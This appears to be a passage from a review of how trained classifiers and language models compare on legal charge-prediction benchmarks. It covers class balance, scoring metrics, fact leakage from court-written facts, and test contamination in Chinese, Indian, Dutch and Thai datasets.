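The classifier is more accurate than the other system on the natural mix of cases but less accurate on the balanced mix, although neither system has changed. The two are equally accurate when about 77% of the cases involve officials.

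Macro-F1 doesn't remove the effect, even though it counts both charges equally. On the natural mix, the language model wrongly labels 133 officials as employees, so only 40 of its 173 "employee" answers are right, a precision of 23%. On the balanced mix, the same error rate gives 70 wrong "employee" answers and 400 right ones, which raises precision to 85%.

*ChJGBench* uses a compromise between the two mixes. If $P(c)$ is the share of charge $c$ among the collected judgments, the benchmark samples that charge with probability

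$$Q(c)=0.3\,P(c)+0.7\,\frac{\sqrt{P(c)}}{\sum_k\sqrt{P(k)}}$$

The square root shrinks the differences between common and rare charges. In the bribery example, the employees' share would rise from 5% to about 15%, and the classifier's lead in accuracy would fall from 9.4 points to 4.4.

Even on balanced test sets, general-purpose language models have not always beaten BERT in published tests. In a 2023 test on a balanced set, BERT beat GPT-4's best prompt when trained on about 100,000 cases but lost when trained on 1,120. In Yang and colleagues' balanced 2026 comparison, BERT and Qwen-Max tied on single-defendant charges.

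### Seven Indian offences and a small training set

Training sets tend to be small when experts must label cases by hand. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases on seven sections of the Indian Penal Code. Their budget of 94 rupees per case limited them to 250 cases per section.

For each section, two legal experts picked cases in which the court had upheld it. They extracted the facts and marked the passages that showed why the section applied, 7,450 in all. In about 37% of cases, the two experts' passages overlapped too little and a senior expert settled the disagreement.

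The seven sections cover rioting (147), making evidence disappear (201), murder (302), rape (376), cheating (420), cruelty to a wife (498A) and criminal intimidation (506). The experts chose them partly because they are easy to tell apart. They left out Section 304, on culpable homicide that does not amount to murder, because it is very similar to Section 302. The test therefore avoids some of the easily confused labels that make a full criminal code difficult.

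The classifiers were trained on 105 to 214 cases per section. The language models' zero-shot prompt contained a description of each section but no cases. The paper's "DeepSeek" is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, so it is weaker than R1.

InLegalBERT's headline score of 0.82 is labelled macro-F1 in the results table but accuracy in the text, so it is unclear what it measures. It doesn't match the plain average of the model's seven F1 scores, which is 0.79. The second column below gives that average for each model.

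| | Reported macro-F1 | Average of the seven F1 scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained classifiers* | | |
| InLegalBERT | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LegalBERT | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Longformer | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| *Zero-shot* | | |
| DeepSeek | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.47 | 0.46 |

InLegalBERT is ahead of DeepSeek by 0.18 on the reported scores and by 0.13 on the recalculated plain averages. DeepSeek is behind BERT and Longformer and level with RoBERTa on the reported scores, but it is ahead of all three on the plain averages. All five classifiers have a reported score above their plain average, so Adhikary and colleagues may have averaged the classifiers' results differently.

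InLegalBERT and BERT had the same training cases, so InLegalBERT's lead of 0.15 or more over BERT probably comes from its earlier training on Indian legal documents. Those documents could include some of the test judgments, which have been public for years.

A small training set hurts performance on some labels more than others. BERT had 116 training cases for criminal intimidation and 118 for cruelty, but its F1 was 0.06 for intimidation and 0.86 for cruelty. Cruelty cases often mention dowry demands, which are easy to learn from a few examples, while threats occur in many kinds of crime. Claude scored 0.39 on intimidation with no training cases.

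F1 also gives full credit for a right answer reached for a wrong reason. In one case, GPT-4 correctly predicted a charge of rioting at a hospital but justified it with a passage about a scuffle. The experts had marked a different passage, in which the accused led a group that assaulted a doctor and threatened other staff.

### Several defendants, several charges

CAIL-small and CAIL-big contain only cases with one defendant and one charge. *MultiJustice* tests models without that filter. Its dataset has 5,000 cases of each of four kinds and covers 306 charges. *MultiJustice* trained each classifier on 4,000 cases of one kind and tested it on 500. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then F1.

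| | One defendant, one charge | One defendant, several charges | Several defendants, one charge | Several defendants, several charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, trained | 78.6 / 78.6 | 44.6 / 66.3 | 77.8 / 77.8 | 29.8 / 60.1 |
| Lawformer, trained | 81.4 / 81.4 | 52.0 / 72.4 | 78.0 / 78.0 | 34.8 / 61.7 |
| InternLM2, no example | 55.4 / 59.7 | 37.2 / 67.3 | 55.6 / 62.3 | 26.0 / 57.8 |
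| InternLM2, one similar case | 61.8 / 65.0 | 58.6 / 82.4 | 69.2 / 73.4 | 37.2 / 68.4 |
| InternLM2, trained | 84.6 / 85.3 | 80.2 / 91.8 | 81.4 / 81.0 | 56.2 / 80.8 |

With no example in the prompt, InternLM2 is 23 points less accurate than BERT on the simplest cases, but less than 4 points behind on cases with several defendants and several charges. With one similar case in the prompt, InternLM2 beats both BERT and Lawformer on cases with several charges, though the example came from the test set. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of case, BERT would lead InternLM2 without an example by 14 points.

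Additional charges cause most of the drop in accuracy. When there is only one charge, InternLM2's accuracy without an example is the same for one defendant as for several.

The ranking also depends on the score used. InternLM2's zero-shot accuracy is 18 points lower for defendants with several charges than for those with one, but its F1 is almost 8 points higher. Accuracy seems to require the complete list of charges, while F1 gives partial credit. For defendants with several charges, InternLM2 scores slightly higher than BERT on F1.

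InternLM2 lost only 4 points of accuracy on the same defendants after training on the same number of cases as BERT, so BERT's fall is not a general weakness of trained models. InternLM2 writes its answer as text, which may make it easier to produce a list.

### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

Courts write up the facts after deciding the case, so the wording may already point to the charge, as "secretly stole" did in Yan's case. *MultiJustice* masks exact charge names in the facts, but this would not remove a paraphrase of the legal definition.

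*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much such clues can distort a ranking. Its tasks, such as telling a Dutch judgment from an advisory opinion, are simpler than charge prediction. On that task, a program that only searched the text for the names of the possible answers got 96% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ovcharov then masked the names and tested nine language models again, which revealed a real difference between the models that the names had hidden. On the Dutch task, Qwen3-32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 0.6 points to 47.6. In a similar French test, Qwen3-235B was 2.3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 before masking, but afterwards Claude led the next-best model by 8.8 points.

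Clues to a charge are harder to remove, because the facts have to describe the crime. *LegalReasoner* (2025) used GPT-4 and legal experts to screen fact descriptions and revise or remove those that could give away the outcome. But it had first expanded the descriptions with material from the final judgments, so the outcome may still have influenced their content.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gave models the evidence instead of the facts found by the court. It used 657 Chinese civil cases and asked whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each of the plaintiff's claims. In one case, a tenant claimed to have moved out of a shop on 31 May, but the landlord claimed that the tenant was still there on 7 July. A model given the evidence has to resolve this conflict, which the judge has already settled in the court's version of the facts.

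In a third version, the model first predicts the facts from the evidence and then uses them to predict the outcome.

| Accuracy (%) | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |

Giving the models the court's version of the facts raised the scores of GPT-4o and Claude by about five points but did not raise the small Llama model's score. This widened the gap between strong and weak models, the opposite of what Ovcharov found. Almost all of GPT-4o's gain came from cases in which the defendant had submitted no evidence. In those cases, the court's findings may reveal whether it accepted the plaintiff's unopposed account.

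The evidence lists also come from finished judgments, so they may be tidier than a real case file. A classifier that has learned courts' typical phrases for each crime might lose more accuracy than a language model if it had to work from witness statements, but Liu and colleagues didn't test trained classifiers or criminal cases.

### Judgments that the model may have read

A test is *contaminated* if its cases were in the model's training data. CAIL2018 has been public since 2018 and its judgments come from a public website, so any recent general-purpose model could have been trained on them, including the charges. *ChJGBench* uses judgments from 2019 to 2024 from the same website and acknowledges that it can't rule out contamination. If a model remembers the answers, the test overstates its lead over a classifier trained on separate cases.

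Researchers can seldom inspect a model's training data, but they can look for signs that it has memorised the test material. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) has a model pick the original version of a tax-law test question from several options. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) changes the names in passages from US court opinions to see whether models need to recognise a case to answer correctly. Given only a case's citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right legal holding from five options 74.4% of the time, so it had clearly memorised many cases. pplx-decider scored 71.2% on the same test, but it did not rely on this knowledge when given the full passages, where its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.4% after the names were replaced with fictitious ones.

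Memorisation probably affects results on famous cases the most. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models memorise judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, especially widely discussed ones. Ordinary theft cases are discussed much less, so models are less likely to have memorised them.

The most direct check for memorization is to test models on cases decided after their training ended. Accuracy on new cases can also drop because the cases themselves have changed, so the comparison needs a control. Ovcharov compared decisions up to 2023 with decisions from 2025 onwards, within the same labels. All nine models did slightly worse on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the drop. If it did, the drop should be largest for models that could have seen only the older decisions, but accuracy fell by 2.1 and 2.4 points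 for the two Llama models in that position and by 3.0 points for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.

In *VERDICT*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese charge-prediction test set from judgments issued after 1 January 2025, later than the training data of the language models they used. They also tested most of their systems on CAIL-small.

| Charge accuracy (%) | CAIL-small | Cases from 2025 |
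|---|---|---|
| TopJudge, trained | 81.2 | 72.2 |
| CTM, trained | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| LADAN, trained | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| EPM, trained | 79.1 | 73.4 |
| NeurJudge, trained | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B in several roles | 68.0 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with retrieved statutes | not reported | 81.4 |

All five classifiers beat Qwen by at least 11 points on the old cases but lose to it on the new ones. In the Qwen system, copies of the model act as clerk, assistant and judges and can search statutes and apparently a store of past cases, so this is not a zero-shot result. DeepSeek-V3 did even better, and its 83.0% on law articles also beat all five classifiers.

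Qwen's accuracy rose by almost ten points on the new cases, when it should have fallen if Qwen had relied on remembered CAIL2018 cases. This is some evidence against contamination, but it isn't conclusive because the new set may have easier cases or a different mix of charges. Repeating the comparison with the same number of cases per charge in both periods would control for the mix of charges. The classifiers' losses probably have more to do with their old training data, which no longer matches what courts write.

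The classifier chosen for comparison can also change a language model's ranking. BERT's charge accuracy on CAIL-small was 87.5% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 75.9% in Liao and colleagues' tests. A language model with 80% accuracy would rank below BERT by the first result but above it by the second.

### The models of December 2026

The strongest public models now include Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 series. There appear to be no published scores for any of them on predicting criminal charges or law articles from the facts. The closest published results are Lu and colleagues' from early 2026, for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *PROSLEX* used GPT-4 and a version of Claude from May 2025.

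*ChJGBench* came out in November 2026, but the newest models it tests are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its charge task would also be a poor way to measure progress since then. Every model had an F1 between 0.960 and 0.977 except WisdomInterrogatory, a legal model that scored 0.468. Nearly all of the variation between models comes from WisdomInterrogatory, although the paper suggests that the task may help distinguish stronger models. Scores for the same model typically varied by up to 0.004 between runs, so most of the differences among the leaders could be due to chance. The task is probably too easy because the prompt summarises the charges raised. Models have more room to improve at citing provisions.

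*NitiBench+* includes the newer models, but it tests answers to questions about Thai law. On criminal law, Gemini 4 Argon scored 7.51, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.38 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.31, apparently out of ten. The older Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.74. On narcotics law, which the benchmark counts separately, Gemini 4 Argon fell to 6.39, behind the other three.
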